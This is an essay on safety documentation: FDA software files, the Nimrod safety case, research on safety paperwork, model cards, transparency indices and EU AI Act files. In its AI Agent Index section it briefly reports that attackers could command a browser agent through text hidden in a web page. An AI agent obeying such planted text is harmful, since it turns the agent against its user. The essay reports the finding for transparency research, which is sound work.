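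The institute also reports that some manufacturers write requirements that cover every heading in IEC 62304 but are useless to developers. Even large corporations, it says, sometimes produce two versions, one for auditors and one for developers. It gives no count, so the practice may be rare. Still, this separation of documents from work is what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and it occurs even though the standard assigns documents to development activities.

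### AI-enabled devices

For a device that uses machine learning, the FDA asks the manufacturer to answer further questions in the software description:

- Which methods and models did it use?
- What data informed the model, from which populations, and how, when and where did someone collect them?
- What did the manufacturer do to find and address bias and other limitations?
- How does it make the model's development, performance and limits transparent?

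These questions are the same at both levels. The material added at the Enhanced level suits conventional software better than a trained model. A unit test can show that the retinal program loads an image correctly, but it is weak evidence of whether the model recognises disease in patients unlike those in its training data. The added material therefore helps a reviewer less with the model than with a ventilator's control software.

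Updates are another difficulty, because manufacturers may want to retrain a model after the FDA has reviewed it. The FDA was already concerned about changes to ordinary software in 2005, when it believed that most software-related problems in the field, including recalls, involved software that manufacturers had revised since the premarket review. Some of those revisions had not required a new review.

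A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes, and if the FDA accepts the plan, changes consistent with it need no new submission. For example, the maker of the retinal program might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera and set the accuracy that the new version must reach before release. The FDA can require such performance conditions, labelling that helps people use the changed device safely, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

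Under the plan, the FDA makes its decision before the new model exists. It does not have to review each update, but it relies on the manufacturer to run the promised tests and to recognise when a change falls outside the plan. A loosely written plan would leave much of that judgement to the company that wants to release the update. The FDA has written separate guidance on these plans, and in January 2025 it issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle.

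The documents in all these schemes go to the regulator, and the public sees much less. The FDA publishes summaries for devices it authorises, but the manufacturer may have given the FDA more information about the training data than the summary includes. A full submission does not help a doctor who has no access to it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users, where appropriate, how to work around known faults, but its question about transparency only requires them to explain to the FDA what they disclose to others. Patients and independent researchers therefore cannot check the training data, the unit tests or the reasons for choosing Basic unless the manufacturer or the FDA releases them.

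## The Nimrod safety case: a document that missed the danger

The FDA warns manufacturers against compiling a device's design history long after they have built it. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) tried to do something similar when it documented the safety of the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod safety case ended in 2005. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

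The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. He published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech he gave to nuclear engineers after becoming a judge, he described a culture of "paper safety" that had replaced real safety.

### A hot pipe beside a fuel tank

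XV230 had recently refuelled in the air. The Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct in a bay next to one of the fuel tanks. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first fire warning.

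The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor added a supplementary conditioning pack in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the conditioning-pack duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call".

### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

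In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave picked out four features of the Nimrod safety case. The MOD had outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the base where crews flew and maintained the Nimrods, had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Forty percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or reduced.

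He also said that the MOD had outsourced the work "entirely", but according to the executive summary published by Parallel Project Training, the MOD's own Nimrod project team carried out the third phase. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, so all three had a chance to catch the mistake.

BAE Systems listed the fatal hazard as H73 but did not assess it properly, leaving it both "Open" and "Unclassified". Overall, it left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and many of these entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. According to the Review, BAE Systems deliberately hid the amount of unfinished work from its customer at the handover meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that the task was complete.

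The MOD team could have discovered the gap by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the project without enough supervision. When the team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

The Review traces much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. People who believe this have little reason to look for a fatal flaw, and the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. Finishing the document completed a contract and met a regulation. But the fleet was flying throughout, so no first flight or release depended on the result, and unfinished work on a hazard did not ground any aircraft.

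An inquiry of this kind is good evidence of what people wrote, read and signed. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident is harder to establish. A competent team would very probably have recognised the danger of fuel and a very hot pipe in the same bay, especially since H73 was already on the list. But to prevent the accident, the MOD would then have had to spend money or restrict refuelling, when it was cutting costs and had not heeded the warning of the ruptured duct.

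### Twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave's criticism went beyond the Nimrod. He listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, which fall under five causes.

| Cause | Shortcomings |
|---|---|
| Wrong author | Project teams routinely hired consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft. Operators and maintainers contributed too little. |
| Wrong purpose | Authors wrote to comply with the rules. They argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. |
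| Wrong proportion | The documents were too long and the language was obscure. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. The cost was out of proportion to the risk. |
| No upkeep | Authors dug through design papers from decades earlier. They assessed old aircraft as designed and ignored their age. Finished documents stayed on the shelf. |
| Audits of process only | Auditors checked how people had produced the safety case, not whether it was right. |

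These causes reinforce one another. A consultant who has never maintained the aircraft has to rely on old design papers, which don't show how its parts have worn. A long report also helps the consultant justify the invoice. Haddon-Cave found that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some safety cases. An auditor who checks only whether a document exists and follows the required format would pass those safety cases.

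*Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Haddon-Cave as finding these problems in "a significant proportion" of the MOD's safety cases. He relied on informed judgement rather than a count. His inquiry also started from a crash, so he had more reason to examine bad documents than good ones.

In 2001 Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, reported similar faults in railway safety cases. Witnesses told him that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. A senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective". So the MOD could have known about most of these problems before BAE Systems finished its part of the work.

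### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described seven traps for people who write safety cases. Haddon-Cave recommended the list to his audience of nuclear engineers:

- In an apologetic safety case, authors explain away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much.
- With a document-centred view, the aim becomes to produce a document instead of a convincing argument. Kelly thought this the biggest trap.
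- An approximation to the truth leaves out the awkward details. An author might claim that every hazard is under control and refer readers to a hazard log in which the position is much less clear.
- A prescriptive safety case has become routine, with a great deal of detail that doesn't add up to an argument.
- Shelf-ware is a safety case so hard to find or read that nobody opens it again.
- An imbalance of skills arises when a team has somebody to build the argument but nobody able to challenge it.
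- The illusion of pictures is the confidence that people get from large, colourful diagrams, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

The Nimrod safety case fell into several of these. The approximation to the truth, for instance, was the claim at the handover that the task was complete, when 40% of the entries on the hazard list were still open.

Haddon-Cave was especially wary of goal structuring notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram, and had seen drawings several yards long. The top claim is usually that the system is safe, so an author can start with the desired answer and look for evidence to support it. But the diagram can also help a critic see which evidence each claim rests on, so its value depends on whether somebody tries to find flaws in the argument.

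### SHAPED and the case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", because the old name implies from the start that the system is safe. The MOD's definition likewise required an argument that the system is safe. He proposed a more modest definition that required reasonable confirmation that people are keeping the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly advised safety case writers to argue that the risks are controlled and to point out where they are not.

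He summed up his advice on writing them in the acronym SHAPED:

- Succinct: short enough for people to read.
- Home-grown: written and maintained within the services or by their regulator, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.
- Accessible: available to those on the front line who could use it.
- Proportionate: with effort and cost that match the risk.
- Easy to understand: in plain language.
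- Document-lite: with as little paper as the job allows.

A brief argument may leave out the evidence a reader needs to test it. For the railways, Cullen had suggested that a safety case need only state the methods used and where to find the details. The details then stay in separate records, so this works only if those records exist and the reader can get them.

Writing a safety case in-house does not guarantee that it will be sound either. The MOD's own team rated H73 "Tolerable". People inside an organisation know more about the equipment, but they may also share the organisation's assumptions and deadlines. The strongest part of the home-grown principle is therefore the role it gives to mechanics and aircrew, who know how the aircraft behaves in service and would be the first to suffer from a mistake.

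Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management" in 2017. He thought they help people anticipate and reduce risks when used properly. Others have since applied the idea to AI, including OpenAI, which has proposed safety cases for training. The Nimrod case is a warning about how people write and review safety cases, but it does not show that aircraft would be safer without them.

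### Why organisations produce such papers

The Nimrod inquiry can explain one failure in detail. Safety researchers have tried to explain why documents like the Nimrod safety case appear in so many workplaces.

*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to begin. For example, a contract might forbid a builder to start until a risk assessment exists. Once somebody writes the assessment, the work starts, whether or not anyone has reduced the risk. Any document required before work can proceed can be used in this way.

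They describe four ways in which such a document can mislead. First, its contents become more speculative than useful. Second, writing an assumption down makes it look more real. Third, people satisfy their need to solve a problem by writing about it, without solving it. Fourth, they begin to manage the document instead of the problem. BAE Systems' recommendations for further work illustrate the third, since adding an entry to a hazard list can look like progress even though the hot pipe is still in the bay.

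This goes further than Meyer and Rowan, who left open whether decoupling does harm. If people take more risk because they believe a document has dealt with it, the document has made the work more dangerous. Hutchinson and his co-authors offer a plausible theory of how this happens. Investigators can use it to decide what to look for, but it cannot show how often it happens.

Andrew Rae, one of the three, has also worked with David Provan on the difference between "safety work" and "the safety of work". *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020) explains the difference to Australian workplace inspectors. The safety of work depends on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and the way people do the task. Safety work is everything else an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, safety cases and meetings.

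A risk assessment protects people only if someone reads it, changes a plan because of it, and sees that the change reaches the workplace. Rae told the inspectors that organisations have other reasons to continue safety work even when it protects nobody: to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

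Rae said that regulators ask for documents because the work itself is often out of sight. For example, when roadside crews maintain water systems, even their own company has to telephone the supervisor to find them, and the crew may work differently once a visitor arrives. An inspector can read a document at any time. This is a good practical reason to regulate documents, but it also lets a company satisfy the inspector by improving only the documents.

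Provan and Rae acknowledged that safety work sometimes makes a large difference, but claimed that very little specific evidence connects particular activities to safer work. The talk is an argument supported by experience and anecdotes, so it can justify asking for evidence about a given document but not discarding it.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of how people see the problem. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and trade union representatives, about "safety clutter". Rae and others introduced this term in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that are done in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer.

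The interviewees described paperwork that served no purpose, had grown too large or no longer matched the work. One contractor's representative said a company had kept its journey form for drivers after installing real-time vehicle tracking. A union representative complained of 32-page method statements. An employers' representative said sites had added a short risk card because nobody read the long statements, so workers now had two documents for the same hazards. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors in a year, each with a different view of what its system should contain.

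These interviews are good evidence that people across the industry consider some safety paperwork useless, and they help explain how it accumulates, but they cannot show that it causes injuries. The research's funders included a workplace safety regulator and large contractors, who would save money by doing less paperwork. Lim and colleagues warn that practitioners disagree about what counts as clutter and that nobody has tested what happens when a company removes it. Some forms may protect people in ways that those who fill them in do not notice.

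Clutter and a false safety case also need different remedies. The journey form probably wasted drivers' time, and the company could have dropped it. Dropping the Nimrod safety case would have saved the £400,000 that Aerossurance says it cost, but the hot pipe would still have gone unexamined. The aircraft needed a competent analysis instead.

### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement that December that the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, but he did not name the four it had refused. Ministers declined to change who decides whether an aircraft may fly. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the Defence Secretary telling Parliament that the heads of the services must keep responsibility for releasing aircraft into service. The new regulator would provide assurance but would not make that decision. Blackburn objected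 that ministers would not be directly accountable for another accident, but he did not link this arrangement to any of the four refusals.

The regulator was the Military Aviation Authority, which the MOD (2009) said would include an independent body to audit air safety. The authority began work in April 2010, as DefenceTalk reported. It issued new regulations in August 2011. The government also agreed to a new structure of "duty holders", a joint accident investigation branch for the three services and a new approach to safety cases.

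The name "risk case" did not replace "safety case". The Military Aviation Authority's manual on the subject, *MASSC*, keeps the older term, and its chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases uses the Nimrod and Kelly's traps as teaching material. Other MOD guidance describes the safety case as best practice.

Opinions differ on how well the reforms worked. In 2013 Haddon-Cave praised the authority for making rapid progress towards becoming a world-class organisation. The RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft in 2016 because of electrical faults, and a seminar the next year discussed their poor wiring maintenance and an insulation material implicated in a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance wrote that this raised questions about the progress since 2006, but credited the people then in charge with positive action. Neither opinion is based on a measured comparison of safety before and after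 the reforms.

The evidence on safety cases in general is not much firmer. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cited two studies that suggested a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight. The paper *Safety Cases* asks which research methods could supply such evidence, and how safety cases are supposed to produce their benefits. Accident figures alone would not show whether safety cases work for the MOD. Losses like that of XV230 are rare, and the ministry changed its regulator, its accident investigations and its safety cases at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change had made a difference.

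## Model cards: what machine-learning teams write and leave out

Regulations required the MOD to produce a safety case for the Nimrod, but most teams that share a machine-learning model document it voluntarily, in formats that researchers devised. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, after people had reused models for purposes their developers never intended. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin, contents and limits. It is named after the sheets that come with electronic components.

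Neither format has a risk tier. A model card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the format with a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, using the same sections for both. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a model's failure for one group.

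Developers can usually publish a model without anyone checking its documentation. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, labels each model's README file "Model Card" and offers advice on writing one. But Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the site did not check the card's contents when somebody published a model. Developers could release a model with an empty card or none at all, and many did.

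### Which sections people filled in

In the largest study of these cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections each one contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
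|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had trained the model. The training settings are already in the code, while describing a model's limits takes further tests and some thought about who might use it. The average card had 191 words. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% warned against misuse. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, which defeats the main purpose of the original proposal. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling.

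The environmental sections are an exception. Their share was also rising, but 542 of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found appeared to come from two automated model-building tools, with wording identical to the tools' template. So automation can fill in sections that people would otherwise leave out, at least when a computer can calculate the contents, as it can with a training run's carbon emissions.

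A keyword search cannot distinguish a useful section from an empty phrase. Bhat and colleagues read a smaller set of 132 documents by hand, asking 22 yes-or-no questions about each. The set included 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that did not claim to be model cards. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information asked about. About a third named uses for which the model was unsuitable, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described what the developers had done about ethical problems or gave any measurement of them.

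The cards from companies and GitHub generally covered more than those from Hugging Face, which were about as informative as the documents that did not mention model cards. Labeling every README a model card had therefore changed little. Hugging Face's own staff had written at least four of the Hugging Face cards on the developers' behalf.

A "yes" could mean very little, because the questions tested only whether a topic appeared, not whether the information was right or complete. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not say which data it meant or whether it had checked the result. NVIDIA's card for a model that detects people, bags and faces in images was much better. It warned that the model might fail on objects that were smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, and in poor light. A customer who wants to count passengers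 on a dark platform can use that warning to judge whether the model is suitable.

### What happened when researchers added better cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 models that ranked among the site's 5,000 most downloaded but had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged just under 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and used 92 similar models with poor cards as a control group.

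They added the cards in two batches a week apart. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for their controls, so the cards had no visible effect in that batch.

The researchers suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing. The three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the control models were measured over the same holiday. A small sample is a more likely explanation for the difference. The experiment gives some reason to think that cards attract users, but the results from the larger batch suggest otherwise.

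More downloads would not show that model cards made anyone safer. If a card warns people that a model is wrong for their purpose, the best outcome may be that they don't download it. A developer who wants a popular model might therefore write more about how to use it and less about where it fails.

### How much companies disclosed in 2025

More recent cards look fuller in some respects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. Technical details were still far more common than information about risk. These figures can't be compared with those for 2022 to measure progress, because the sample was small and the categories were different.

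Larger companies publish much more than a typical Hugging Face user does, and frontier developers publish system cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data or lets outsiders reproduce its risk tests. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. Companies could respond and clarify before the scores became final.

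The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. Most published many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the answers.

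The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall must come from a harder test, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter because the old ones had rewarded vague answers. The averages alone don't show how much of the fall these changes explain. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was well above average.

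The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask for documentation that consumers don't, which would fit Winecoff and Bogen's finding that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. The index does not measure whether a model is safe, and it partly measures how much effort a company put into answering, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

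A second index covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or editing files, with limited human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents. A second person checked every entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

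Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. They filled all eight fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine developers' entries included results on the agent's capabilities.

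The index shows no sign that developers keep the fullest safety records for the agents that act with least supervision. Agents that operate a web browser work with more autonomy than chat agents, yet 60% of their safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Perplexity's Comet, one of these browser agents, was among the most autonomous in the index. Once a user gives it a task, it carries on without asking for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that attackers could give it commands through text hidden in a malicious web page.

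A developer that leaves a field empty may still have done the testing. HubSpot, which sells agents for business tasks, stated that a security firm had tried to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results. The way companies build agents also makes documentation harder. Most agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the model's documentation can't describe what happens once another company has connected the model to tools and a customer's files. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card.

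### Why people skip the work

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed the evidence on whether documentation has the benefits its supporters expect. Much of that evidence comes from artificial settings: they classified eleven of the studies as laboratory studies and only seven as studies of practitioners in their ordinary work. Researchers had tested many of the proposed formats only by filling in the form themselves, which does not show whether anyone will use it in practice.

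The evidence is most encouraging when documents are used to start conversations. Practitioners often skim a document and then arrange a meeting, and designers generally prefer talking to the data scientists to reading what they wrote, but the document still helps them ask better questions. This benefit disappears when a company uses another company's model and can't talk to its developers, as is usually the case with models downloaded from Hugging Face.

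There is some evidence that documents make people think about harm. In a laboratory study by Karen Boyd (2021), practitioners who had a description of their dataset were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting. But those without it often recognised similar problems once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. The review's support for the broadest claim, that documentation makes development more rigorous and efficient overall, consists mainly of arguments from people who design the formats and opinions from practitioners.

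An ethnographic study of how organisations document the data they label suggests why noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it (Miceli et al., 2021). The practitioners understood that identities such as race are complex and partly social, but their organisation still sorted people into mutually exclusive categories because business demands largely determined what it recorded. Asking the practitioners to reflect more would not have changed the categories, since they had no authority over them.

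Practitioners give several reasons for documenting badly or not at all, the simplest being lack of time. In early trials of one detailed format for datasets, completing the document took two to three hours, not counting the time needed to collect the information. An organisation with hundreds of datasets would have to repeat that work for each one, and risk tiers are meant to ease this burden.

Another difficulty is that different teams collect the data, train the model and build the product, so no single group sees the whole of development. Each tends to record only what it needs itself, leaving out information that outsiders would need. Developers also often feel unqualified to predict how other people might misuse their model, and some worry that a list of ethical concerns would give readers a false sense of security. Winecoff and Bogen suggest, but do not report as a finding, that fear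 of lawsuits or bad publicity could discourage people from writing down a harm.

A model card's intended readers may not exist, or may not read for long. One participant in a study of model cards told the researchers, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds". Developers who suspect this have little reason to write carefully. Many are also unsure how much detail to include, so they imitate an existing card, whether or not it suits their model. Some make honest mistakes, such as writing that bias was not relevant to their system because they misunderstood how it arises.

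These reasons call for different remedies. Better templates could settle how much detail to include, and automation could save time, but neither would give a developer the authority to delay a release.

### Writing the card inside the notebook

Data scientists do much of their work in computational notebooks, files that mix code, results and notes. Bhat and colleagues thought people might write better model cards if they could write them in the notebook while building the model. They built DocML, which adds a panel beside the notebook with the sections of a model card. When the user points at a heading, DocML explains what belongs there and links to good examples. It also warns about empty sections when the user exports the card.

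DocML also provides a simple form of traceability by linking parts of the card to the code they describe. Someone reading about how the team cleaned the data can jump to the code that did it. The tool finds some of these links automatically and lets the user correct them.

The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. Half of them used the tool. Everyone first learned about the model card proposal, and the DocML group also watched a short tutorial. Each person then received an unfinished notebook and a poor model card, and spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card. Without telling the participants, the researchers had planted three mistakes in the card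 where it did not match the notebook.

DocML appears to have changed what people paid attention to. Most of its users read the explanations of the sections, and three of the eight wrote about ethics, noting for example that the model used race as an input. People without the tool wrote mainly about the model's performance, and none of them mentioned ethics. They also spent a lot of time scrolling through the notebook to find the code that a section described.

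With only three people, the difference could be due to chance. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 participants were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the DocML group one time in ten. One of the three also had a technical fault and could not use DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight, which would happen by chance one time in five.

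DocML did not help people find the planted mistakes. Each group of eight could have made 24 corrections, but the group with DocML made nine and the group without it made ten. Winecoff and Bogen cite this experiment as showing that people make more errors when they document with separate tools. The inconsistencies between the card and the notebook support that claim, but the correction counts don't. In the first task, six of the eight people without DocML corrected the card and left the notebook's own notes unchanged, compared with only two in the DocML group. Keeping the card and notes consistent is useful, but both could still be wrong about the code.

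The experiment gives modest support to the claim that prompts in the workflow broaden what people write, but none to the claim that they make it more accurate. The setting also made the prompts hard to judge. Bhat and colleagues point out that they had just reminded both groups about model cards, whereas a data scientist at work may not have thought about one for months. The participants also had no manager waiting for the release. Outside an experiment, teams may not use such a tool at all. The Model Card Toolkit, a related tool, had been available since 2020, but the researchers' search of GitHub found only one project with a model card that used it.

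The paper's summary describes a benefit for "long-term documentation quality", but each session lasted about an hour, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe how a model and its card change over time. They did not measure whether the cards were still accurate months later, whether readers made better decisions with them, or whether writing about ethics led anyone to change a model. Measuring these outcomes would require following working teams through several versions of a model and comparing each card with the code and test results from the same time.

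## The EU AI Act and templates that follow the development lifecycle

Hugging Face lets developers publish a model with an empty card, but a company will soon have to complete a technical file before selling a hiring tool in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into classes and requires different documents for each. For most systems, the class depends on what people use the system for. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and end up in other companies' products, have their own classes.

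### What each class must document

| Class | What puts a system or model in it | What the developer documents | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | None of the uses that the Act regulates | No technical file | Not applicable |
| High risk | A use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or a safety role in a product covered by Annex I, such as a lift | A technical file with the contents of Annex IV, as Article 11 requires | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
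| General-purpose model | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | An Annex XI file on design, training, data and energy use; information for companies that build on the model; a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, or a decision by the European Commission | All of the above, with testing methods and results; under the Code of Practice, also a safety framework and a Model Report | 2 August 2025 |

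The Act also bans some uses. For others, such as chatbots, it mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Companies do not need a technical file to meet this requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires a provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) to complete the file for a high-risk system before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine groups of information, from the system's purpose and version to the plan for monitoring it after sale. Most of these are descriptions, but the file must also contain the test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign every test report. A reader can therefore compare the provider's summary of the tests with the records. The provider must also explain its key design choices and the assumptions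 behind them, and describe the changes it has made over the system's life.

Annex IV has no tiers. It requires the same nine groups of information, "as applicable", for a tool that ranks job applicants and for software that helps keep a lift safe, so providers must work out how much detail each item needs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system for analysing job applications needs a different assessment from one that inspects car bodies. *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner) gives an example of how the detail might increase with the stakes. The operating conditions of a question-answering system may be just a limit on question length, while a driverless vehicle needs a systematic description of the conditions it can handle, which is usually a large document in itself.

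A provider can conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. For hiring tools and most other Annex III uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, without a certificate from an outside body. National authorities can demand the provider's documentation later, so they may discover a mistake only after a hiring tool has rejected applicants.

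### The 2026 changes and the short form

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for Annex I products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules for general-purpose AI kept their 2025 start, with enforcement from August 2026. No provider has yet had to produce an Annex IV file, so there is no record of how well these files describe real systems.

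Small firms may give the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The amended Article 11 extends this option to small mid-caps, which are firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. The Commission must design a simplified form, which firms that choose this option must use and the bodies that certify products must accept. Eligibility depends on company size rather than on the harm a failure could do, which is the basis for the FDA's tiers, even though a start-up's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's. The form still has to cover the Annex IV elements, so its value will depend on how much detail the Commission lets firms leave out.

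### General-purpose models and the Model Report

Since a general-purpose model has no single use, the Act classifies it by capability instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the first condition. Training compute is easy to measure early, but it is only a proxy for danger. A smaller model that is good at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it.

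Providers of general-purpose models generally have to give information to the companies that build on them. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these companies need to understand the model well to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model can't complete its Annex IV file alone. However, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), free open-source models are exempt from both the Annex XI file and the information for downstream companies. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

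The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes what developers of the riskiest models should write. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. Its safety chapter calls for a safety framework, which must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

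In the Model Report, the company has to justify its decision to release the model. It explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin is left, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, and how it reached the decision. It also describes the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, attaches any reports by outside evaluators, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from its tests. The samples let a reader at the AI Office see, for instance, whether the model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the testers' software broke.

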